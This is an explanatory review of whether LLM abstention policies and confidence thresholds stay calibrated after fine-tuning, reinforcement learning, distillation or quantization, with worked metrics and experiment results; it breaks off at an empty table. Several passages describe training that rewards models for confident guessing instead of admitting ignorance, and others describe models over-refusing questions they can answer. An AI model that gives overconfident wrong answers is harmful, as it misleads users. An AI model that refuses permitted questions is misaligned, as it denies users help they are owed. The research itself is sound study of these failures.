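# Do learned abstention policies stay calibrated after further training, distillation or quantization?

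## What an abstention policy is and when it counts as calibrated

A large language model that lacks the answer to a question often produces a fluent but wrong one. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by responding "I don't know", either because the model lacks the answer or because nobody could answer the question as posed. An abstention policy is whatever determines whether the model answers or abstains.

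Developers fit such a policy to a particular model by finding out where that model goes wrong, but they usually change the model afterwards. They may fine-tune it (continue its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They may also distil it, training a student model on its outputs, or quantize it, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Any of these can shift the knowledge boundary, the line between the questions a model usually answers correctly and those it usually does not. A policy that suited the old boundary may then make the resulting model refuse questions it could answer or attempt questions it will get wrong.

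*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, groups the reasons for abstaining into three categories: the question may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Refusals of harmful requests belong to the third category and have little to do with what a model knows. The survey also recognises partial abstention, as when a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess, though many experiments classify every response as either an answer or an abstention.

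### Two forms of policy

An abstention policy can be trained into the model's weights or applied as a threshold on a confidence score. In the first form, the model learns to give replies like "I don't know" from training examples of questions answered that way. In the second, the system computes a score for each answer and withholds the answer if the score is too low. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, a confidence it states in words, the agreement among several sampled answers, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Engineers can adjust the threshold without changing the model, but changing the trained behavior usually takes more training.

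An early recipe for the trained form came from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. It has four steps.

1. Put every question in a training set to the model and compare its answers with the correct ones.
2. Split the questions into those the model got right ("certain") and those it got wrong ("uncertain").
3. Rewrite the examples. In the main version each question keeps its correct answer and gains the words "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In a variant, the uncertain questions lose their answers and get one of 16 stock phrases instead, such as "It is not known."
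4. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten set in the ordinary way.

Refusal-aware tuning fine-tunes a model on data in which "I don't know" replaces the answer to every question the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-13B with ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. Before tuning, the model answered 42% of the test questions correctly. Afterwards it answered only 44% of them, but 87% of those answers were right. Over the whole test, correct answers fell from 42% to about 38% and wrong ones from 58% to about 6%.

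After ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with all the correct answers left in, the model got 67% correct. The labels in step 2 describe the model before training, so they can become outdated during fine-tuning.

### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

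p − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c.

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which means when

p ≥ c / (1 + c).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a guess never lowers the score. Most benchmarks score models this way.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the other end. They propose that a test should state a confidence target t in its instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error, which makes t the break-even point. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75. The formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds.)

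The threshold on p, the chance that the model's answer is correct, depends only on the penalty for an error, c. Changing the model changes p. With c = 3, answering a question with a 70% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. If further training raises the chance to 80%, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer. A system that could measure p exactly would never need a new threshold. Real systems have only a score that serves as a proxy for p, so a threshold fitted on an earlier version becomes stale once the relation between the score and p changes.

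Designers who train models to refuse also choose a threshold, often without stating a penalty. One method in *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) samples ten answers to each question and treats the question as known if at least one is correct. If the share of correct answers is read as an estimate of p, this cut-off of 0.1 is right only when the penalty for an error is a ninth of a point. A user who minds errors more than that would want the model to refuse much more often, even before anyone changes the model.

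### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. In the definition that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use, a predictor is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

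ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Take 100 answers in two groups:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus overall accuracy, is smaller, at 0.74 − 0.66 = 0.08, because the model is overconfident in the upper group and underconfident in the lower one, and the two errors partly cancel. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a system with its threshold at 0.75 will answer the sixty questions in the upper group and score 42 − 18 × 3 = −12, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

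Ranking is a separate property that describes how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The example above has an AUROC of about 0.55, so its ranking is also poor.

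Confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to every confidence and changes nothing else, AUROC stays the same, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, but a threshold of 0.75 now admits answers that used to score 0.65. Moving the threshold to 0.85 restores the old behaviour. If fine-tuning scrambles the order of the scores instead, no threshold will restore it. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to refuse.

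ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions, and it measures the calibration of only one confidence score. A model's word probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it states in words is not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

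A trained refusal has no numerical confidence attached, so ECE does not apply to it directly. An evaluator can instead count over-refusals, where the model abstains on a question it would currently answer correctly, and under-refusals, where it answers a question on which it should currently abstain. A trained policy is calibrated, in this looser sense, when both are rare. Measuring only one is not enough, since a model that refuses every question never under-refuses. The answer rate, the share of questions the model answers, is not enough either, because it can hold steady while the policy refuses the wrong questions.

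### Unknown and unanswerable questions

The difference between unknown and unanswerable questions matters a great deal once a model changes. An unknown question has an answer that a particular model lacks but a later one may have. For example, Zhang and colleagues asked their tuned model "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?", and it did not know the answer, physics. A later model that has learned his field should stop refusing the question. Another of their test questions, "How long is the typical lifespan of Leogoteo in the wild?", is unanswerable because there is no such creature. A later model should still refuse to give a lifespan, though it may well have become better or worse at recognizing the false premise.

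The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines two kinds of unknown. A piece of knowledge is a model-specific unknown if people know it but the model, with weights θ, gives the correct answer a probability below some cut-off ε under every phrasing of the question. It is a model-agnostic unknown if people do not know it either, so that no pair of question and correct answer exists. Only the first definition depends on θ, so retraining can move questions into or out of the model-specific set but cannot change the model-agnostic one. The survey has a further category for knowledge that a model shows under some phrasings but not others. Which side of the boundary these questions fall on depends partly on who asks them and how.

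Models score differently on unknown and unanswerable questions. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer, to declare the question itself defective, or to declare it beyond their ability. They used each model's own errors to identify the questions beyond its ability, so this set differed between models. They gave each model an F1 score for each kind of declaration, combining precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for defective questions and 29.0 for its own limits, while Qwen3-8B, without step-by-step thinking mode, scored 69.8 and 4.0. On mathematics, however, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher for its own limits (70.7) than for defective questions (57.6).

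The clearest contrast is between two versions of Qwen3-235B on mathematics, scored on whether they gave the right reason for abstaining. The version without a thinking mode scored 70.4 for defective questions and 84.8 for its own limits. The thinking version was about as accurate and scored 68.1 for defective questions, but 0.0 for its own limits. It could still have abstained on questions beyond its limits while wrongly calling the question defective. Testing only on defective questions would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

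Older results support the same conclusion. With the replacement variant of R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B refused more than 99% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that do have answers, it answered 43% of the test questions and got 43% of those wrong.

A good result on a benchmark of unanswerable questions, such as *AbstentionBench* (2025), is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify what it doesn't know. Fixed sets of unknown questions also go out of date. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023 so that the Llama 2 models of the time could not know the answers. A model trained on later text may know many of the answers, and refusing those questions would then be a mistake.

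### The same policy on a changed model

In a made-up case, a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 answerable questions. Its policy fits perfectly because the model answers those 600 and refuses the other 400. Further training then teaches the model 150 of the answers it lacked and makes it forget 50 it had, so it now knows 700. The policy has not changed, so the model still answers the same 600 questions and refuses the same 400.

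The model now over-refuses 150 of the 700 questions it knows (21%) and under-refuses 50 of the 300 it does not know (17%). Its answer rate is still 60%, so monitoring that figure alone would not detect the change. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the old model scored 600. The new model scores 550 − 150 = 400, although it knows more. It would score 700 with a policy fitted to its present knowledge.

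Real boundaries may overlap more than those in the made-up case. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) maps what several models know across a bank of facts. Each model did not know 67–93% of the facts in each language. One model's list of unknown facts predicted those of a model from another family with a precision of 0.76 to 0.99. In the made-up case, 250 of the 400 old refusals remain correct, a precision of 0.63, which is lower than for any of those pairs. But agreement is more likely when most facts in the bank are unknown to every model, and a stale policy's errors are concentrated among the facts that some models know and others do not.

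The stale policy's score depends on which model's knowledge the evaluator uses as the standard. Some papers on abstention use the model before tuning. Yang and colleagues define a prudence score, the share of refusals among questions that neither the old nor the new model answers correctly, and an over-conservativeness score, the share of refusals among questions the old model got right. Their honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness. If the baseline is the old model's answers before any refusals, the policy in the made-up case earns a perfect score, because it refuses all 400 questions that the old model got wrong and none that it got right. The 150 newly learned questions count as prudent refusals, and the 50 forgotten ones do not lower the score.

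An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, also use a fixed split of known and unknown questions, based on the initial model. They combine an F1 score for answering and an F1 score for abstaining into a reliability score. Forgotten questions do lower the answering score, so the stale policy scores slightly below perfect.

| Measure | Judged by the old model's knowledge | Judged by the current model's knowledge |
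|---|---|---|
| Prudence | 100% | 83% |
| Over-conservativeness | 0% | 21% |
| Honesty score | 100% | 81% |
| F1, abstaining | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| F1, answering | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reliability | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The old standard is defensible. Yang and colleagues wanted to measure how their tuning changed the model's honesty, and they argue that forgetting is a failure of accuracy, which they report separately, rather than of honesty. The two standards nearly agree if tuning barely changes which questions the model can answer, but the change can be large. In An and Xu's experiment with Llama3-8B, accuracy on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least a tenth of the test questions went from wrong to right, and their scoring table has no cell for such questions. They acknowledge that their metrics suit only the evaluation of alignment methods, where the evaluator knows what the model knew beforehand.

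Judging abstention by the model's current knowledge takes more work, because a refusal hides the answer the model would have given. The evaluator has to make the model answer every question and then compare those forced answers with the refusals. One way to do this is with a prompt that rules out abstention, which Ren and colleagues used as a baseline. Forced answers can still understate what the model knows, since a different phrasing of the question might have produced the correct answer.

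## Theory: why a policy fitted to one model misfits the next

An abstention policy can stop fitting a changed model for three reasons. The knowledge boundary may have moved, as in the made-up case of the 1,000 questions. The confidence scores may have moved, so that different answers pass a fixed threshold. Or the habit of abstaining may have weakened, so that the model guesses where it used to reply "I don't know", even though neither its knowledge nor its confidence has increased.

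| What changes | How | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | The model learns answers it lacked | Over-refusal |
| Knowledge boundary | The model forgets answers it had | Under-refusal |
| Confidence scores | They rise while accuracy stays the same | Under-refusal |
| Confidence scores | They fall while accuracy stays the same | Over-refusal |
| Confidence scores | Their order changes | Both |
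| Habit of abstaining | It weakens | Under-refusal |

One round of training can cause several of these changes at once.

The harm from a moved boundary depends on what triggers refusals. A threshold system computes a score from the new model for every question, so its refusals adjust to the new boundary without refitting if the score still tracks the chance of a correct answer. Trained refusals could also adjust if the model has learned to respond to some internal sign of its own uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, which is consistent with this. If the model has instead learned which questions or topics to refuse, it will keep refusing them even after it becomes able to answer them.

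Refusal-aware tuning can change what a model knows while teaching it when to refuse, which makes the training labels out of date. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) calls this "dynamic conflict" and names it as a cause of over-refusal. The paper also describes "static conflict", in which two questions have similar internal representations but one is labelled with a real answer and the other with a refusal. Static conflict causes over-refusal even when the model's knowledge stays the same, so over-refusal straight after tuning does not prove that its knowledge changed.

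### How far a stale threshold can miss

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, derive a simple exact result for moving scores in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. On a multiple-choice question, each candidate's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so likely answers have low scores. The set contains every candidate whose score is at most a cut-off q.

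To get 90% set coverage, an engineer scores the correct answers to questions the model did not train on, then sets q so that about 90% of those scores fall at or below it. With 200 questions, q is the 181st smallest score. The set will then contain the correct answer to a new question at least 90% of the time, provided the new questions come from the same source as the 200 and the same model scores both. One way to turn this into an abstention policy is to answer when the set holds one candidate and abstain when it holds several.

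Let F(t) be the share of questions on which the correct answer scores at most t. The engineer chose q so that F_old(q) is 0.9. After the model changes, coverage at the same cut-off is F_new(q), whatever that happens to be. The loss is the difference between the two curves at one point, and it cannot exceed the largest difference between them anywhere:

F_old(q) − F_new(q) ≤ maxₜ |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|.

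This inequality does not include accuracy. Accuracy depends on which candidate has the highest probability, whereas coverage depends on whether the correct candidate clears a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off admits candidates with a probability of at least 0.1, and the model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.08, where the second option is correct. The set holds the first three options, including the correct one, and the system abstains. If training then doubles every gap between the log-probabilities, the four probabilities become 0.86, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The set now holds only the first option, and the system gives that wrong answer. Accuracy has not changed, because the model's first choice was wrong both times.

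The new model may also face different questions. Inserting a middle term, the new model's coverage on the old questions, splits the loss in two:

F(old model, old task) − F(new model, new task)
= [F(old model, old task) − F(new model, old task)]
+ [F(new model, old task) − F(new model, new task)].

If coverage is 0.90 for the old model on the old questions, it might be 0.80 for the new model on the same questions and 0.75 for the new model on new ones. In that case, 10 of the 15 percentage points lost come from the change of model and 5 from the change of questions. An evaluator who has kept the old questions can measure both parts.

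Shihab and colleagues bound each part separately. The task part is at most the total variation distance between the old and new question distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The bound on the model part assumes that no score changes by more than a constant L times the distance between the old and new weights, and that the density of scores around the cut-off is at most M. Only questions near the cut-off can cross it, so the model part is at most M × L × the distance between the weights. For example, if the density is at most 0.2 per unit of score and no score moves by more than 0.5, at most 10% of the questions cross.

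The assumption about L is strong, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In a large network, L could be so big that the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The inequality between the two curves requires neither assumption. It holds for fine-tuning, distillation and quantization because it does not depend on how the weights changed.

It is only an upper limit, though. Two distributions can differ widely and still agree at q. Coverage can also rise, as it did for some tasks in Shihab and colleagues' experiments. Coverage above the target usually means larger sets, and a system that abstains on large sets will then over-refuse.

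Shihab and colleagues also compared the two possible explanations of coverage change in one small model, Pythia-1.4B. The largest gap between the score distributions explained 89% of the variance in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explained 18%. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since coverage change is itself a gap between the same two distributions, so the weak link with accuracy is the more informative result.

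The same reasoning covers an ordinary confidence threshold. The under-refusal rate is the share of questions the model would get wrong that have confidence above the threshold, and the over-refusal rate is the share it would get right that have confidence below it. When the model changes, each rate moves by at most the largest gap between the old and new confidence distributions for the corresponding group of questions. This bound does not apply directly to trained refusals, which have no explicit score.

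### Confidence that rises without better answers

Sharpening is the simplest way for scores to move. Take a model choosing between two answers, and let g be the gap between the raw scores (logits) it gives them. Its confidence in the preferred answer is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. If training doubles the gap to 2, confidence rises to 0.88. The model still prefers the same answer and is right no more often, but its confidence now passes a threshold of 0.8.

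Suppose the model is right on 73% of such questions, which means it was perfectly calibrated before sharpening. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points for an error, so answering earns an average of 0.73 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.35 points. The old policy abstained for this reason, but the sharpened model answers and loses an average of 0.35 points per question.

With two candidates, doubling every gap keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.94 restores the old decisions. With more than two, the order can change somewhat, so a new threshold may not restore every decision.

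Whether training sharpens confidence depends on what it optimises. Imagine a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is correct for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. Let w be the probability the model gives to A. Pretraining and ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimise cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text, which here is

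−0.7 ln w − 0.3 ln(1 − w).

This is lowest at w = 0.7, where confidence equals accuracy. At w = 0.9 the loss is 0.76 instead of 0.61, so training pushes an overconfident model back down. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks each answer automatically and gives 1 point if it is correct. The expected reward is

0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w,

which is highest at w = 1. The model ends up certain of answer A and right 70% of the time.

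Kalai and colleagues use a more general form of the cross-entropy argument. If multiplying the probabilities of all of a model's high-probability outputs by some factor would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum. So at a minimum, the total probability the model gives those outputs matches their frequency in the training distribution. They point out that this is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns only one probability level.

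*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the idea from exact wordings to meanings. Its theory predicts calibrated answers after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, on questions like those in the training data, if the model can estimate its likely answers from the question alone. Reinforcement learning falls outside the theory, and long step-by-step reasoning can break the last condition. In those cases the theory gives no reason to expect calibration, though it doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't predict that a fine-tuned model will stay calibrated on questions unlike its fine-tuning data, so a model fine-tuned on medical data could be well calibrated on medicine and poorly calibrated on history.

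Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, attribute overconfidence after RLVR to expected reward being linear in the probabilities. They prove that, unless training also rewards variety, putting all the probability on one correct response maximizes expected reward. They state that every best solution has this form, but the proof shows only that one does. A model that divided its probability among several correct responses would earn the same expected reward.

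Certainty about a correct response is not overconfidence either, so the argument needs another step. Ma and colleagues note that a model's scores vary smoothly with its input, so near-certainty on a training question carries over to similar questions, where the answer may be wrong. This is plausible, but it does not establish how large the effect will be.

They also argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. If its confident responses are more often correct, shifting probability towards correct responses also shifts it towards confident ones, which raises mean confidence further. But their derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. The same update also raises accuracy, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could still narrow.

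*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) offers another reason why RLVR does not correct overconfidence. Almost all sampled responses gave the final decision a probability close to 1, whether it was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the responses a model already produces, and here hardly any had moderate confidence.

### When guessing costs nothing

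A model can become less likely to abstain even if its knowledge and confidence don't change. Kalai and colleagues give the main argument, which is the zero-penalty case of the threshold c / (1 + c). If an error and an abstention both score zero, guessing is strictly better than abstaining whenever the best guess has any chance of being right.

The proof assumes that the grader gives only 0 or 1, that abstaining always earns 0, and that at least one of a finite number of possible answers is correct. At least one answer therefore has a probability above zero of being correct, and giving it earns more on average than abstaining. The last assumption fails for unanswerable questions, and the second also fails if the grader gives credit for recognising a false premise. The incentive to guess therefore applies to questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, and training could reduce refusals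 of those while leaving refusals of unanswerable questions intact.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, the incentive changes the weights through each response's "advantage". GRPO samples several responses to a question and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

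Suppose a model responds ten times to a hard question, abstaining six times and guessing four times, with one guess correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The correct guess has an advantage of +3, while each wrong guess and each abstention has −0.33. The advantages sum to +2 for the four guesses and −2 for the six abstentions, so the update favours guessing. If all four guesses had been wrong, every reward would have been zero and the update would have favoured no response. Training therefore directly discourages abstention only on questions the model sometimes gets right, though the habit of guessing may spread to others. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the mean reward in the original example would be −0.8, and the update would favour abstaining.

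Kalai and colleagues' own claim is mostly that developers select models and methods that score well on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the same responses score 0.52 with the method and 0.43 without it.

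The argument allows for later models that abstain as much as earlier ones, or more, because developers can reward abstention, and some evidently do. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors than o4-mini, which answers almost every question. The argument also doesn't establish how fast any decline in abstention will happen, or whether a model that guesses has lost the ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

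It also doesn't directly apply to training without a score. Supervised fine-tuning can make a model abstain less for a different reason, because cross-entropy loss trains the model to abstain about as often as its training examples do. If none of the examples contains "I don't know", the probability of that reply falls. Quantization uses neither rewards nor new examples, so any loss of abstention must come from how it changes the weights.

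### Reusing a confidence estimator on another model

Developers may also carry a confidence estimator from one model to another, for instance from a large teacher to the smaller student that distillation produces. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define the resulting error for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. At any point in a task, the estimator looks at what has happened so far and gives a probability c that the task will succeed. They assume it is calibrated for the teacher. The calibration-transfer gap is its worst error on the student:

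gap = max over c of |student's success rate when the estimate is c − c|.

If the student succeeds in 55% of the cases where the estimator gives a confidence of 0.8, the gap is at least 0.25. ECE averages the errors, but this measure takes the largest one, so a rare confidence level can determine its value. The same definition applies to a model before and after fine-tuning or quantization. An estimator calibrated for a weaker version would tend to underrate a stronger one and make it refuse too often.

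Lin and colleagues give two reasons why the gap can grow over long tasks. One is that small departures from the teacher's behaviour add up until the student is in situations the estimator was not trained on. If the student has a 2% chance of departing from the teacher's path at each step, about 18% of its runs will have departed after 10 steps and 64% after 50.

The other is that a weaker student may fail from a position where the teacher would have succeeded. Suppose the teacher completes each remaining step with a probability of 0.99 and the student with 0.97, that steps are independent, and that one failed step ruins the task:

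| Remaining steps | Teacher succeeds | Student succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 17 points |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 39 points |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 13 points |

As tasks get longer, the gap between the two models grows and then shrinks, because both usually fail on very long tasks.

Calibrating each step separately would not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both, and multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 for the whole task. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, the true probability is 0.5 when both succeed on heads, and zero when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

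For an agent, it is also harder to split the error into a model part and a task part, because the student's own actions determine which situations it meets, so changing the model also changes the task distribution. Training the student on its own attempts might help, since it then practises in the situations it will reach. Lin and colleagues found no test of whether this narrows the gap, and none of the 120 papers in their core collection measured calibration of task success on a student's own runs.

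### What experiments can test

The bound on coverage loss is a mathematical fact, so experiments cannot refute it, but they can measure how large the shifts are in practice and contradict explanations of their causes.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| After further training, over-refusals concentrate on questions the model has newly learned to answer | Over-refusals are just as common on questions it could answer all along |
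| Set coverage at an old cut-off can fall while accuracy holds | Coverage falls only when accuracy does |
| Training that mainly sharpens confidence raises ECE but barely changes AUROC | AUROC drops sharply too, so that no new threshold can restore the old policy |
| Supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration on questions like its training data; RLVR often does not | Fine-tuned models are just as overconfident on such questions |
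| RLVR that gives zero for abstaining reduces refusals, and a large enough penalty for errors prevents this | Refusals fall equally fast with the penalty |
| An estimator fitted on a strong teacher is too optimistic about a weaker student | The student's success rate matches the estimates, even on long tasks |

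## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model refuse too much or too little, depending largely on the training examples. Tuning on many "I don't know" examples tends to make it refuse too much. Tuning on answers alone tends to make it refuse too little, because it unlearns abstention, forgets answers it had, or becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

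### Refusal labels that go out of date

Refusal-aware tuning can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which such tuning cut accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy fell from 24.65% to 15.93%.

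The paper blames static conflict (similar questions with opposite labels) and dynamic conflict (refusal labels that go out of date during the tuning).

To look for dynamic conflict, the researchers ran a short trial fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered correctly with high confidence. They then retested it on the 5,175 questions for which it had originally given the correct option a probability below 0.5. That probability had risen on 69% of them, although the trial had not taught the model their answers. On TriviaQA, the equivalent figure was between 12% and 22.5%, depending on the size of the trial.

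The 69% probably overstates how many labels went out of date. A rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts, even though the model would still get the question wrong, and random changes alone would raise about half of the probabilities. Among the 8,867 questions that started at 0.5 or above, the probability rose on only 13%. The trial may therefore have made the model's probabilities less extreme instead of giving it access to more answers. The TriviaQA test is stricter because it measures correctness as the share of ten sampled answers that are right, which rises only if the model gets at least one more right. Luck in the sampling can cause that too.

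The paper's remedy, CRaFT, uses the trial to clean the training data:

1. Measure how often the model answers each training question correctly, and how certain it is.
2. Give a copy of the model the trial tuning and measure its correctness on every question again.
3. Discard the questions that the original model usually got wrong but on which the copy improved.
4. From the rest, keep the questions the original model got right with the most certainty, and relabel as "I don't know" those it got wrong with the least certainty.
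5. Fine-tune the original model on this smaller set.

Step 3 deals with dynamic conflict and step 4 with static conflict. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages of all test questions. For every row except the first, the prompt invites the model to reply "I don't know".

| Version of the model | MMLU correct | MMLU wrong | MMLU refused | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA refused |
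|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, ordinary prompt | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Untuned | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, but it refused more questions than standard refusal-aware tuning did. Across two models and four test sets, it gave both fewer correct answers and fewer wrong answers in seven of the eight comparisons. On MMLU, it gave 10.6 points fewer correct answers and 12.0 points fewer wrong ones, which is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 times the credit for a correct one. The paper's own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, sets this penalty at the untuned model's ratio of correct to wrong answers.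 That ratio is about 2 on MMLU, so CRaFT scores higher there, 34.0 to 20.4.

A version of CRaFT that discards stale labels but ignores certainty offers a more direct test of the dynamic explanation. It gave fewer correct answers than standard refusal-aware tuning in all eight comparisons, whereas removing stale labels should restore correct answers if those labels cause over-refusal. The test is imperfect because every training set contained four refusals for each answer, so other refusals replaced the discarded ones and may have taught the model to refuse more consistently. Still, the experiments give better evidence that labels can become stale than that stale labels cause much of the over-refusal.

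Some of the accuracy lost under refusal-aware tuning may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from over-refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no refusals in the training data, cut correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%, a drop more than half as large as the one under refusal-aware tuning.

Later work supports the static explanation more strongly. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Many known and unknown questions lay close together near the probe's dividing line, where a lucky guess or a badly formatted answer can decide the label. The researchers discarded the 75% of questions nearest the line and did refusal-aware tuning on the rest, using the probe's predictions to decide which questions to relabel.

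On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's F1 score for answering was 80.9 with this method and 77.3 with R-Tuning. Its F1 score for abstaining was also higher, at 73.7 compared with 71.6, so neither score improved at the other's expense. Qwen3-8B also improved on both scores. With the probe's labels but no questions discarded, Llama scored 78.8 for answering and 72.8 for abstaining, so the new labels accounted for part of the gain and the filtering for the rest. The probe was applied to the model before tuning, so this experiment does not test whether the labels went out of date afterwards.

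### Losing the habit of abstaining

The ordinary fine-tuning row in the table shows the opposite problem. With the same prompt, the untuned model refused 33% of the MMLU questions, but after training on 5,000 multiple-choice questions with their answers it refused none. The effect spread to ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions in the same multiple-choice format, and refusals there fell from 20% to zero. After the separate tuning on TriviaQA, refusals fell from 25% to 7% on that set but stayed at about 30% on Natural Questions. Abstention may therefore depend partly on the kind of question.

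In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a more complete loss. They taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts using three question-and-answer datasets. PISTOL and TOFU consist of invented facts, and the third covers news from the first half of 2025, after both models' training data ended. They then asked unrelated questions that the models should not be able to answer, and human judges decided whether each response properly acknowledged a lack of knowledge.

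For example, they asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's training data ended. The untuned model said it was not aware of any such announcement. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, an unrelated dataset, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

The table gives the percentage of suitable "I don't know" responses on the main test.

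| Training method | Llama, PISTOL | Llama, TOFU | Llama, news | Qwen, PISTOL | Qwen, TOFU | Qwen, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
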